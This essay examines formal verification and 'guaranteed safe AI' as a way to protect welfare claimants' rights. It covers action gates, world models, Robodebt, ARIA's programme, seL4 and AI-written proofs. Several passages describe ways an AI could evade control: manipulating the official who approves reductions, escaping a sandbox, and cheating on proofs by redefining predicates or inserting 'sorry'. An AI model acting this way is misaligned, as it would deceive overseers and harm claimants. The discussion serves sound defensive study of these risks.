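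The gate can't check whether the reasons in the notice are true. It also can't detect manipulation. A notice might correctly state the claimant's right to appeal and then add, also correctly, that the agency sometimes refers people to the police after reviewing their cases. Many claimants would decide not to appeal, and the log would record only that the agency had sent the notice. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside the scope of their method because these depend on what a text means.

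The agency can move some of the letter's content into the part the gate checks. For example, the agent could choose a reason from a fixed list, and ordinary software could copy the income figure from the database and insert a standard paragraph about appeals. The gate could then guarantee that the figure in the letter matches the agency's records. But the letter would be less helpful to claimants with unusual circumstances, and the records might be wrong.

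The official's decision is a more serious weakness. The gate opens when an official approves a reduction, and a more capable AI may be better at getting that approval, even though, as Moon and Varshney correctly stress, it can't defeat the gate through the actions the gate covers. The AI could summarise the file in a way that makes the claimant look dishonest, or bring forward difficult cases late on a Friday, and the gate would still be working as its proof describes. To make this harder, the agency could use ordinary software to show officials the original documents and choose the order of cases.

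### Duties to act

A gate works by refusing requests, so it can't make an AI system do anything. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. This limit causes few problems for the rule on stopping payments, because a claimant keeps her income if the agent does nothing.

A guardian AI may commit a violation by doing nothing. Suppose it has to alert a judge whenever the police hold someone for more than 48 hours without a hearing. If it doesn't send the alert, the person remains in a cell, but the gate has no forbidden action to refuse.

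Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about switching off AI systems. Disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so they recommend a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. Ordinary software could back up the guardian too. After 48 hours, a verified timer would check the court records and send the alert itself if it found no hearing. The engineer could then prove that the software sends the alert on time, whatever the guardian does.

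However, a duty that a timer can perform doesn't need a guardian AI. A guardian would be more useful for noticing things that ordinary software can't, such as a pattern of injuries in prisoners' medical notes. The engineer could require a daily report on each prisoner and have the timer alert an inspector if a report is missing. But the guardian could meet this requirement by filing "no concerns" every day. The timer could also send the inspector to every prison automatically, which would work for ten prisoners but probably not for ten thousand.

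The gate may block an action that protects someone. If the agent discovers that a typing error has made a claimant's payment too low, a gate that requires an official to approve every change will make her wait for the correction. The agency could let the agent restore payments without approval, up to the last valid award. An engineer can prove that this exception never leads to a payment above that award, which limits the cost of a mistaken correction.

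### The assumption that every effect passes through the gate

The theorem about the gate covers only the events in its model. To apply it to a real claimant, the agency has to assume that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the gate. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity". It fails if the AI can open its own network connection, if a tool has an undocumented way to write files, or if a fault in the operating system lets the AI's program escape its limits.

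They recommend adding a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, but sandboxes usually come without a proof that the isolation holds. One widely used kind relies on the Linux kernel, and in April 2026 researchers disclosed a serious kernel flaw that had existed for nearly a decade. Also in 2026, AI agents reached outside systems during tests that their developers had thought were isolated.

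The welfare agency's most important precaution is to list every account and program that can change the payments table, including the year-end batch job, and remove that permission from all of them except the gate. The database would then reject a direct change even if the agent found a way to attempt one. The list also has to include every account and program that can change the payment calendar or the claimants' bank details.

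## What the proof must assume about the world

The welfare agency can prove from its own records that it sent a claimant a notice at least 14 days before an official's decision. The software that sends the notice also writes the log entry, so the proof depends on almost nothing outside the agency. An engineer would also need a model of the postal service and the claimant to prove that the notice informed her.

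Suppose that 99% of letters reach the address on file, 95% of those addresses are current, 90% of the people who receive a letter open it, and 85% of those who open it understand it. The share of claimants whom the notice informs is then

$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72$$

The figures are illustrative, but they show that a fairly high rate at every stage can still leave more than a quarter of claimants uninformed, even when the log contains a notice for all of them. The uninformed claimants would probably include many who most need a warning, such as those who move often or read poorly.

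The table sorts the predicates in the running example by how much of the world a proof about each must describe, from least to most.

| Predicate | What the proof must describe | An assumption that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The software issued a notice | The agency's own software | Nobody has altered the log |
| Fourteen days passed | A clock | The clock is right |
| An official approved the reduction | The software and its login system | The official was the person using the account |
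| The money reached the claimant | The bank | The bank processes payments on time |
| The letter arrived | The post and the claimant's housing | She still lives at the address on file |
| Her income was above the limit | Her employers and the tax records | The records show when she earned the money |
| The official considered her reply | The official's attention and workload | Someone who opens a document reads it |
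| She understood the notice | Her language, health and reading ability | She reads about as well as the average claimant |

An agency can sometimes replace a predicate with one that requires fewer assumptions about the world. Recorded delivery costs more than ordinary post, and the signature can stand in for "the letter arrived", although a neighbour may have signed. A phone call also costs more, but if an official asks the claimant to explain the decision in her own words, the recording is decent evidence that she understood it.

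### Six levels of world model

Guaranteed safe AI relies on a world model to connect a system's outputs to what happens to people. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. Their examples for each level are approximate.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The agent learned from old files in which most claimants replied |
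| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model plays the part of claimants |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against models of their own | An AI system proposes explanations for missing replies, and researchers check that it takes the known ones seriously |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts audit in full | Experts check every link between printing a letter and reading it |
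| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A model of the circuits in the agency's clock |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The gate lowers no payment without a recorded decision, whatever anyone outside it does |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down and level 5 because the proof doesn't need any. One system can combine several levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to use stronger models for hardware than for social life.

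Level 3 is probably the best anyone can hope for where claimants and officials are concerned, and Level 4 wouldn't help much even if it were possible. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a proof in the strong sense as one showing that the laws of physics make a harm impossible. That is a sensible goal for a machine that must never synthesise smallpox, but a lawful reduction and an unlawful one can be physically identical, since both lower a number in a database.

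### People as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their alternative is nondeterminism. The world model lists a set B of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them:

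$$\forall b \in B:\quad S \parallel b \models \varphi$$

This starts from the over-approximate environment, in which claimants may do anything, and lets the engineer limit their behaviour to a set B. Behaviours in B may be random. For example, B could contain every behaviour in which a claimant has between an 80% and 97% chance of opening a letter, without specifying the chance for any particular person.

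A large B suits rules that restrain the agency. The gate's proof succeeds even if B includes claimants who never reply and officials who approve everything, because the rule doesn't depend on either. But the same B makes a proof of "the claimant understood the notice" fail, because B includes claimants who throw the notice away. The engineer can make the proof succeed by removing that behaviour from B, but the theorem that every claimant understands her notice would then assume that every claimant reads it.

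Choosing B is therefore partly a decision about whom the guarantee covers. If B includes only people who open their letters within a week, the theorem does not cover someone who is in hospital for a month. A lawyer with no knowledge of formal logic could review that choice if it were explained in plain English.

### How small errors in the model add up

World models will contain errors, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for their effect. Suppose that the verifier has proved a specification for n steps, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

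$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

All n steps must go as the model describes, and each does so with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 steps, the guarantee is about 99% over 100 steps and 90% over 1,000. Over 10,000 steps it is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

At 100,000 steps, the guarantee is below 0.005%. To keep a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps, the agency would need an ε of about one in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a model of the post, let alone a model of claimants.

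The 37% is a lower bound on the chance that nothing goes wrong in all 10,000 steps. It doesn't mean that the agency wrongs 63% of claimants. If each case takes 20 steps, 10,000 steps cover 500 cases, and about one error is expected among them. A single claimant is guaranteed at least a (1 − 0.0001)²⁰, or 99.8%, chance of an error-free case. The agency's lawyers will care about the 37% and the claimant about the 99.8%, so a published guarantee should state how many steps it covers.

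The multiplication also assumes that the error rate at each step stays below ε even after the earlier steps have succeeded. If engineers know only the overall rate for each step, they must use the weaker bound 1 − nε, which is zero in this example. Errors in social systems tend to cluster. After a year without errors, a postal strike may invalidate every delivery assumption in a city for two weeks.

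Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This keeps n small for each proof, but it reduces the number of errors over a year only if people use the interruptions to find out what has changed and correct the model.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to apply a false assumption to hundreds of thousands of people. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. When people didn't supply payslips, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, the scheme assumed they had earned the total evenly across the fortnights and treated any shortfall in their reported income as evidence of a debt.

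In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme found that it had been unlawful and called it "crude and cruel". Two years earlier, the Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

In this example with simplified benefit rules, averaging creates a false debt. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. The software spreads her annual income of $13,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $500 each. It calculates that she was overpaid 0.5 × (500 − 150) = $175 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and bills her for $2,275 that she does not owe.

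In the terms of a world model, with X for her annual income and x₁, …, x₂₆ for her income in each fortnight, the scheme allowed a single possibility:

$$x_1 = x_2 = \dots = x_{26} = X/26$$

The tax record supports only a much weaker statement, that her income belongs to the set of all sequences with the right total:

$$B = \{(x_1,\dots,x_{26}) : x_t \ge 0,\;\; x_1 + \dots + x_{26} = X\}$$

If a verifier has to prove a debt for every sequence in B, it immediately finds a counterexample in the sequence where she earned everything before she claimed benefits, which is what actually happened. Even if she had claimed benefits all year and reported no income, the tax record would prove a debt of only $600, because she could have earned nearly all the money in one fortnight, while averaging would have produced a bill of $4,550.

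Whether formal verification would have caught the error depends on what the engineers tried to prove. They could have missed it while proving that the software averaged incomes correctly, or even that no debt arises without a shortfall, if the second proof relied on the scheme's own model of income. The rule on notice, reply and decision might have slowed the scheme, but some letters went to old addresses, and an official who believed in averaging could have approved every debt.

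The proof over the set B would have failed and so exposed the problem. So would a proof that the system raises no debt unless the file contains evidence of what the person earned in each fortnight the debt covers. This specification follows the statute and needs no model of income. It is a safety property about the agency's own records, and the first averaged debt would have violated it. An engineer who encoded the benefit rules in a language like Catala would have met the same difficulty earlier, because the calculation takes fortnightly income as its input and the tax record doesn't supply it.

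But it isn't clear that a failed proof would have changed much. Government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the scheme went ahead. A counterexample from a verifier is harder to dispute than a legal opinion, but officials might have ignored it just as easily.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can justify applying a proof about a model to the world. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that people can prove things only about simplified and uncertain representations of reality. Nora Ammann quotes him at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of his examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor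 wouldn't stop the computer.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, makes a similar argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves that a system is safe according to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather the developer spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

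Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting its exact value. Such an over-approximate model is enough for a proof to hold in the real world. Ammann and Dalrymple et al. add that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

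Dickson's objection does little to weaken procedural guarantees. The rule for the welfare agent is closer to the guarantee for the lander's software than to a guarantee of landing, and a claimant still benefits if no payment can fall without a recorded decision. His objection does seem right for outcomes such as "she understood the notice". Ammann's reply holds in principle, but a model that allows for everything a claimant might do is too permissive to support a proof that she understood anything.

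Hatfield-Dodds prefers threat modelling, but undervalues the fact that a proof can't be completed until the engineer has stated every assumption it uses. A list of threats includes only what people thought of. If the proof needs letters to arrive within three days, the model has to include that assumption, and a claimant's lawyer can find it there and produce a letter that took nine days. The lawyer still has to look outside the model for anything the engineer left out, and threat modelling is a good way to do that.

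Dalrymple and colleagues also argue from the danger itself. The most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require them to predict the world well. If that kind of prediction is feasible, they reason, then people can build sufficiently accurate world models too. This argument may hold for AI takeover, but it doesn't carry over to ordinary violations of rights, which a system can cause without predicting anyone's behaviour. Robodebt, for example, estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26.

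### Replacing a prediction with a decision

Hatfield-Dodds also criticised a proposal by Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines. As he understood it, each machine would have to prove that a sequence was safe for humans before making it. He thought such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied that they had never proposed this. A biosafety board would list the sequences it judged safe, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Nobody would have to predict a molecule's effects by formal methods. This is a good answer, and it applies unusually well to rights because the law already works this way. A judge authorises a search, and the police needn't prove for themselves that it is justified. Under the welfare rule, the gate likewise checks for an official's decision, which is far easier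 than checking whether the claimant deserves the money.

The drawback of this reply is that everything now depends on the board or the official. In the Robodebt case, a list of approved methods for calculating debts would not have helped if the department had written it, because the department had approved averaging.

### Guarantees for one person

Dickson says advocates of the approach hope to guarantee 0% failure rates for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe objects that the approach doesn't rely on a 0% failure rate, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Martinez Suñe reads the proposal correctly, but a bound on the probability of harm still allows violations of individual people's rights.

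Ammann rebuts objections to the approach, but considers it less suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. She also doesn't think it promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

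Rights belong to individuals, so the law of large numbers is of limited help in proving that they are protected. It may let an agency predict that 3% of its letters will go astray next month, but not that a particular claimant's letter will arrive. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that prevents an AI from exploiting it. Nobody seems to have a worked example. A set containing every possible reaction to a letter would be sound, but the proof would then have to account for a claimant who gives up her appeal after one frightening sentence.

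Hatfield-Dodds has complained that advocates describe narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, then cite the need for guarantees on advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. An agency could easily do the same with rights, proving something modest about its log and then advertising a system that provably respects due process.

The critics also doubt that better AI will solve the modelling problem. Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but thinks modelling and specification are harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with those too, by suggesting parts of a model and producing surprising counterexamples, while human experts keep the model in a form they can audit. Such an assistant might well have asked the designers of Robodebt about people with seasonal jobs, but it couldn't have worked out what a particular person earned in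 a particular fortnight without their payslips.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme that ARIA, the British research agency, backed with £59 million. Dalrymple designed it and published its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in February 2024. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), ARIA described a "gatekeeper" AI that would assess the risks of other AI agents and keep them within agreed limits in a particular application such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. ARIA wanted to show that this could work where mistakes have serious consequences, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

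By late 2025, ARIA had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme, just as it was about to choose a team. In an interview that ARIA published as *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, because ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the same abilities as the specialised AI.

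Ammann, the new programme director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026; Dalrymple had become a technical adviser, according to ARIA. The £18 million once reserved for machine learning went to open-source software with which people and AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs. Cybersecurity became the first area of application. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. In May 2026 the software was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

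ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because AI-enabled attacks are an urgent problem and software projects produce results quickly. It doesn't present the change as a concession to critics, but cybersecurity is the domain where they were most willing to believe in proofs. It is also where a proof depends least on a world model, since much of the environment is other software. ARIA still hopes to extend the programme's tools to the harder domains of energy, transport and medical devices.

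The programme's long list of possible applications doesn't include public benefits or legal decisions. The nearest entry is probably healthcare triage, which also determines who has to wait. An agency could still use the tools to protect its gate and log from intruders. As noted in the new thesis, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme funds work to help people examine both, and that work may be more useful for rights than the proofs.

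### Monitoring the assumptions

A proof of the form "if the assumptions hold, the system obeys the rule" gives the agency a reason to keep checking the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but has remarked that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. His criticism would be fair if the guarantee were unconditional, but this one needs monitoring because it holds only if the assumptions do. He does have a point that most people wouldn't expect a "guarantee" to need monitoring.

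For the welfare agency, the monitoring might look like this.

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Letters arrive within three days | Returned letters, or late test letters | Hold reductions in the area, send new notices and restart the 14 days |
| The clock is right | Two independent clocks disagree | Hold all reductions |
| Officials consider the replies | An official decides cases faster than anyone could read them | Send those cases to a second official |
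| Income records show when people earned money | Reviewers overturn an unusual share of decisions | Stop using the records as evidence |
| Every change passes through the gate | A payment is lower than the gate's log allows | Restore the payment and close the other route |

Suppose the model assumes that at most 2% of letters come back undelivered. In a week with 1,000 letters, the agency should expect no more than about 20 returns, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 35. If 45 come back, the assumption is almost certainly wrong.

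Other failures produce no warning. Claimants don't reply if their letter is lost or if they accept the decision, so the two cases look the same in the log. The agency would have to ask claimants, for example by phoning 300 chosen at random. If all 300 had received their letters, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of letters go missing, at least among people who answer the phone.

An alarm also takes time to go off. If the agency makes two million reductions a year and needs two weeks to notice a broken assumption, it will have made about 77,000 reductions in the meantime, so it needs some way to undo them. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. The verifier has to prove that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover, not that the advanced controller always keeps the system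 safe. It needs to look only a short way ahead, because the backup takes over as soon as the next steps would leave those states.

In the welfare agency, the AI agent would be the advanced controller, and the backup would be ordinary software that restores each payment to its last valid amount. A claimant whose payment is cut on Monday can recover if the money is back before her rent is due on Friday, but software cannot reverse an eviction. The agency could therefore delay each reduction for some days after the official's decision, and cancel pending reductions if an alarm goes off. The agency again needs some model of the claimant's life to estimate how long she can manage without the money, but a cautious guess is enough, because guessing too short a time only delays the reduction.

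When an assumption fails, the right fallback depends on whose rights are at stake. The welfare agency's fallback is to keep paying, which costs money but leaves the claimant no worse off. A guardian AI that monitors for unlawful detention falls back on the verified timer that alerts a judge. Child protection may have no safe fallback, since removing a child and leaving the child at home can both cause lasting harm. The best the software can do there is bring in a person quickly and tell them which assumption failed.

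Once the agency has chosen a fallback, an engineer can prove that the gate applies it. The formula has the same form as the one that protects a claimant while her request for a hearing is pending:

$$\text{always}\;\forall c:\;\text{lower}(c) \rightarrow \neg\big(\neg\,\text{cleared}\;\text{since}\;\text{alarm}\big)$$

After an alarm, no payment may be reduced until someone has cleared the alarm. That person shouldn't be the manager whose savings target depends on the reductions. The agency should also review the decisions it made while the assumption was false.

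Robodebt had warning signs of this kind. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled in individual cases that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal those rulings, but it kept averaging until 2019. A gate that treated an adverse ruling as an alarm would have held every averaged debt until someone with authority had responded to the ruling.

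## What verified software shows about the cost and reach of proof

Engineers have been proving practical software correct since the 2000s, so a welfare agency that wants a verified action gate can look at what earlier proofs cost and where the finished systems failed. The proven parts have mostly been reliable, and the faults have appeared just outside them. AI has since made the proofs much cheaper to write.

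### seL4 and the price of a complete proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each of them may access. In 2009 a research group in Sydney finished proving that its C code always behaves as the specification describes. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, the original proof covered 7,500 of 8,700 lines of C and took 200,000 lines itself. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe what the team added later. It proved that the compiled program matches the C code, that no program can change data it has no authority to change, and that a suitable configuration stops information leaking between programs. By then the proofs and specifications ran to 480,000 lines.

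Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, nine of which went into general tools. The whole project cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that repeating it for a new kernel would cost $127 per line. An action gate is simpler than a kernel, and at those rates a 2,000-line gate would cost between $254,000 and $724,000 to write and verify, which a national agency could afford.

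Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before the main verification work began. But the proof assumed that the hand-written assembly code, boot code, processor cache management, and hardware were correct.

The later security proofs show that some kinds of guarantee cost much more than others. The team relied on refinement, which means writing an abstract description A of the kernel and proving that every trace of the code C is also a trace of A. Any trace property P of the description then carries over to the code:

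$$\mathrm{Tr}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(A) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Tr}(A) \subseteq P \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Tr}(C) \subseteq P$$

The proof that data cannot be changed without authority used this shortcut and took 7.4 person-months. The proof that information does not leak took 40.7 person-months because it concerns a hyperproperty, and refinement does not always preserve hyperproperties.

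An abstract description of the welfare agent might let it review any case on either Monday or Tuesday, which gives claimants of every religion the same possibilities. Software that always reviews one religion's cases on Monday and everyone else's on Tuesday would satisfy that description while treating people differently. The seL4 team had a similar problem with information leaks and solved it by removing such choices from the abstract description. That change, including repairs to earlier proofs, took 18.5 person-months. Even for ordinary software, a proof of equal treatment is therefore likely to take several times as much work as a proof about notice.

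### HACMS and the red teams

DARPA, the US defence research agency, had professional attackers test verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The attackers, known as a red team, first had six weeks of access to an ordinary quadcopter, its documentation and its source code. They connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator, and took control (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

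Researchers then rewrote much of the software. They proved that the quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every valid message it receives. Jamming could still stop a message from arriving, just as a lost letter can stop an appeal from reaching the agency. The red team had another six weeks and the new source code but couldn't break in.

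The next round more closely resembled an AI agent behind a gate. A new onboard computer ran seL4, which divided it into two partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. The red team got administrator access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there. It destroyed the camera application during a flight, but in six weeks it could not break out of the partition or interfere with flying. A Boeing helicopter with a similar design also withstood the attack.

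This is good evidence that verified software can confine a program that may do anything, which is how the proof about the gate treats the AI. But the evidence comes from one team's test, under rules that excluded physical attacks and attacks on the hardware. Those rules suited HACMS, which protected an operator from outsiders. A rights guarantee has to protect people from the operator, in this case the welfare agency, which has physical access to its own servers.

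### Bugs in a verified compiler and three distributed systems

Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA wrote CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that its translation of source code into processor instructions preserves the program's meaning. The code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that CompCert took less work than seL4 partly because it is much easier to say what a correct compiler does than what a correct kernel does. The rule on notice and decisions is also short, which should limit the work of proving a gate correct.

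In 2011, the computer scientist John Regehr and his colleagues reported finding 325 bugs in 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. Six were in the front end of CompCert, which Leroy had not yet verified. In one, the compiled program wrongly compared −1 with a truth value. Two more came from CompCert's model of the processor, which omitted the rule that a certain number must fit into 16 bits. Csmith found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert after about six years of processor time, though it found some in the middle part of every other compiler tested.

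Csmith later found programs that made a newer version of CompCert stop with an internal error, according to a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a post on Regehr's blog. This is compatible with the theorem, since a compiler that stops doesn't produce wrong code. Similarly, a gate that crashed would not approve an unlawful reduction, but it might leave a claimant waiting for a correction.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report spending more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that store data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the interface between verified and unverified code, three in the verification tools, and two in specifications. They found none in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although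 they looked specifically for such bugs and mature unverified systems have many of them.

The table pairs some of the bugs with faults that could occur at the welfare agency.

| Location | What went wrong | A similar fault at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Verdi assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece | The gate treats the first scanned page as the claimant's whole reply |
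| Interface | Verdi could mistake text inside a request for a separate command | A sentence in a claimant's letter ends up in the log as an official's decision |
| Interface | Chapar applied an old update again when the network duplicated it | A repeated message cuts a payment that the claimant has since won back |
| Specification | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out one request twice | One decision justifies two reductions |
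| Specification | A check in a Chapar client only tested a condition that was already true | The formula requires a decision only where the file already contains one |
| Tools | IronFleet's build program reported success when the prover had crashed | The agency's website says "verified" after a proof that never finished |

IronFleet's software ignored duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they were proving, as they understood it, didn't cover duplicates. Even specialists in the same field can disagree about what a technical term requires, and "adequate notice" is vaguer than any term in IronFleet.

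This record suggests that a verified gate would rarely allow a reduction that its formula forbids. It would more likely fail because a scanner filed a reply under the wrong case, or because one program wrote 3 April as 3/4 and another read it as 4 March. The gate's inputs also come from officials and the post, sources of error that the three distributed systems didn't have.

An agency should therefore set aside part of its budget for testing the code around the gate. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the interface code was typically a few hundred lines long, and their testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three research prototypes, so it can't provide a failure rate for other software.

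### AI-written proofs

The main obstacle to formal proof used to be human labour. According to the blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, a famous result in algebra, took six years and about 150,000 lines. In 2026, AI agents wrote longer proofs in weeks or months.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used the coding agent Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. Their proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a detailed model of the processor, so it doesn't assume a correct compiler, and it covers the assembly and boot code that seL4's proof assumed to be correct. Among other results, they prove that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

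The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official processor model, which is part of the trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall plan and worked closely on the intermediate specifications. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The theorem covers safety properties but not liveness or noninterference, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, though they point out that one can run xv6 and see that it prints.

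*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes an even quicker project, in which AI agents guided by one researcher wrote and verified a small JavaScript engine in four weeks. The engine produces new machine code while a program runs, and the proof covers all the code it could produce. The theorem states that the engine never crashes, whatever program a user gives it, but not that programs get the right answers. An AI agent also wrote the report. When it appeared, Ebner had not yet released the code or the proofs, so outsiders couldn't run the proof checker themselves.

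| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 8,700 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years, including tools |
| RockSalt | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 102 days, two researchers with AI |
| SafeJIT | 6,500 | 485,000 | 4 weeks, one researcher with AI |

Among the verified systems Fisher and colleagues list, RockSalt is probably the closest to an action gate. It checks programs before a browser runs them and rejects any that could escape their limits.

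Even if both researchers worked on xv6 every day, the project took less than seven person-months. This is still a very large reduction in labour from seL4, although the comparison somewhat overstates AI's effect because the theorems differ and the newer projects used tools and processor models that other people had spent years building.

The verification of xv6 also weakens Fisher and colleagues' older advice against verifying existing software. They argued that it is easier to develop a program and its proof together, but nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it apart from fixing bugs. Agencies have a lot of existing software, though much of it is far larger and messier than xv6, which is a teaching kernel.

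*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports about 5,100 AI-proved theorems on cryptographic code, at an average cost of a few dollars per line. At $5 a line, the AI's share of the work on a 2,000-line gate would cost $10,000. The agency would still have to pay people to write the specification, check it, and test the interface.

The results of automated proving vary with the system and the method. Zhang et al. (2026) gave a specialised prover all 451 theorems from three security projects, and it proved 53.88% of them. That may save an expert a lot of time, but a theorem remains unproved while any step it depends on is missing. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) takes the simpler approach of giving an ordinary coding agent a whole lemma (a smaller theorem used in a larger proof) and letting it find a complete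 proof, without prescribing a method.

AI models have settled open mathematical problems with proofs formalised in Lean, the proof checker that Ebner used. These results provide some independent evidence about the method, since anyone with the files can rerun the checker.

### Why the proof needs less trust than the specification

Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read the 1.6 million lines of their proof, because a program called Rocq checked every step. A proof checker accepts a theorem only if it follows from the axioms by a short list of fixed rules. One rule, for example, allows q to be concluded from p and "p implies q". If an AI instead derives q from p and "r implies q", the checker rejects the step, whether the AI made a mistake or intended to deceive. So a person relying on the proof needs to trust only the small checker, not the AI.

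Bernstein (2026) gives an example of a language model translating proofs from mathematics textbooks into the format of HOL Light, a checker that has survived particularly intense audits. He notes that people who trust such a checker have been happy to let language models write the proofs.

In IronFleet, the mistake was in the program that reported the prover's result, so a perfect checker would not have prevented it. Training that rewards an AI for accepted proofs would also reward it for exploiting a bug in the checker. An agency can reduce both risks by having someone else check the finished proof on a separate computer, using a second checker written by different people.

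The specification has no comparable protection. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't tell whether the statement expresses the right to notice. Suppose an AI has to prove that the system satisfies

$$\text{always}\;\forall c:\;\text{lower}(c) \rightarrow \text{valid\_decision}(c)$$

The proof fails because a batch job bypasses the gate. If the AI is allowed to edit the definitions, it could define valid_decision(c) as true for every case with a case number. The proof would then be easy, the checker would accept it, and the theorem would look the same as before.

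*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software* reports that models still try to "cheat" when they write proofs. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Software can detect both tricks by listing everything a theorem depends on. Ebner reports that SafeJIT contains no "sorry" and that its only unusual axioms come from one automated proof tool. A bad definition is harder to detect because the checker processes it like any other definition.

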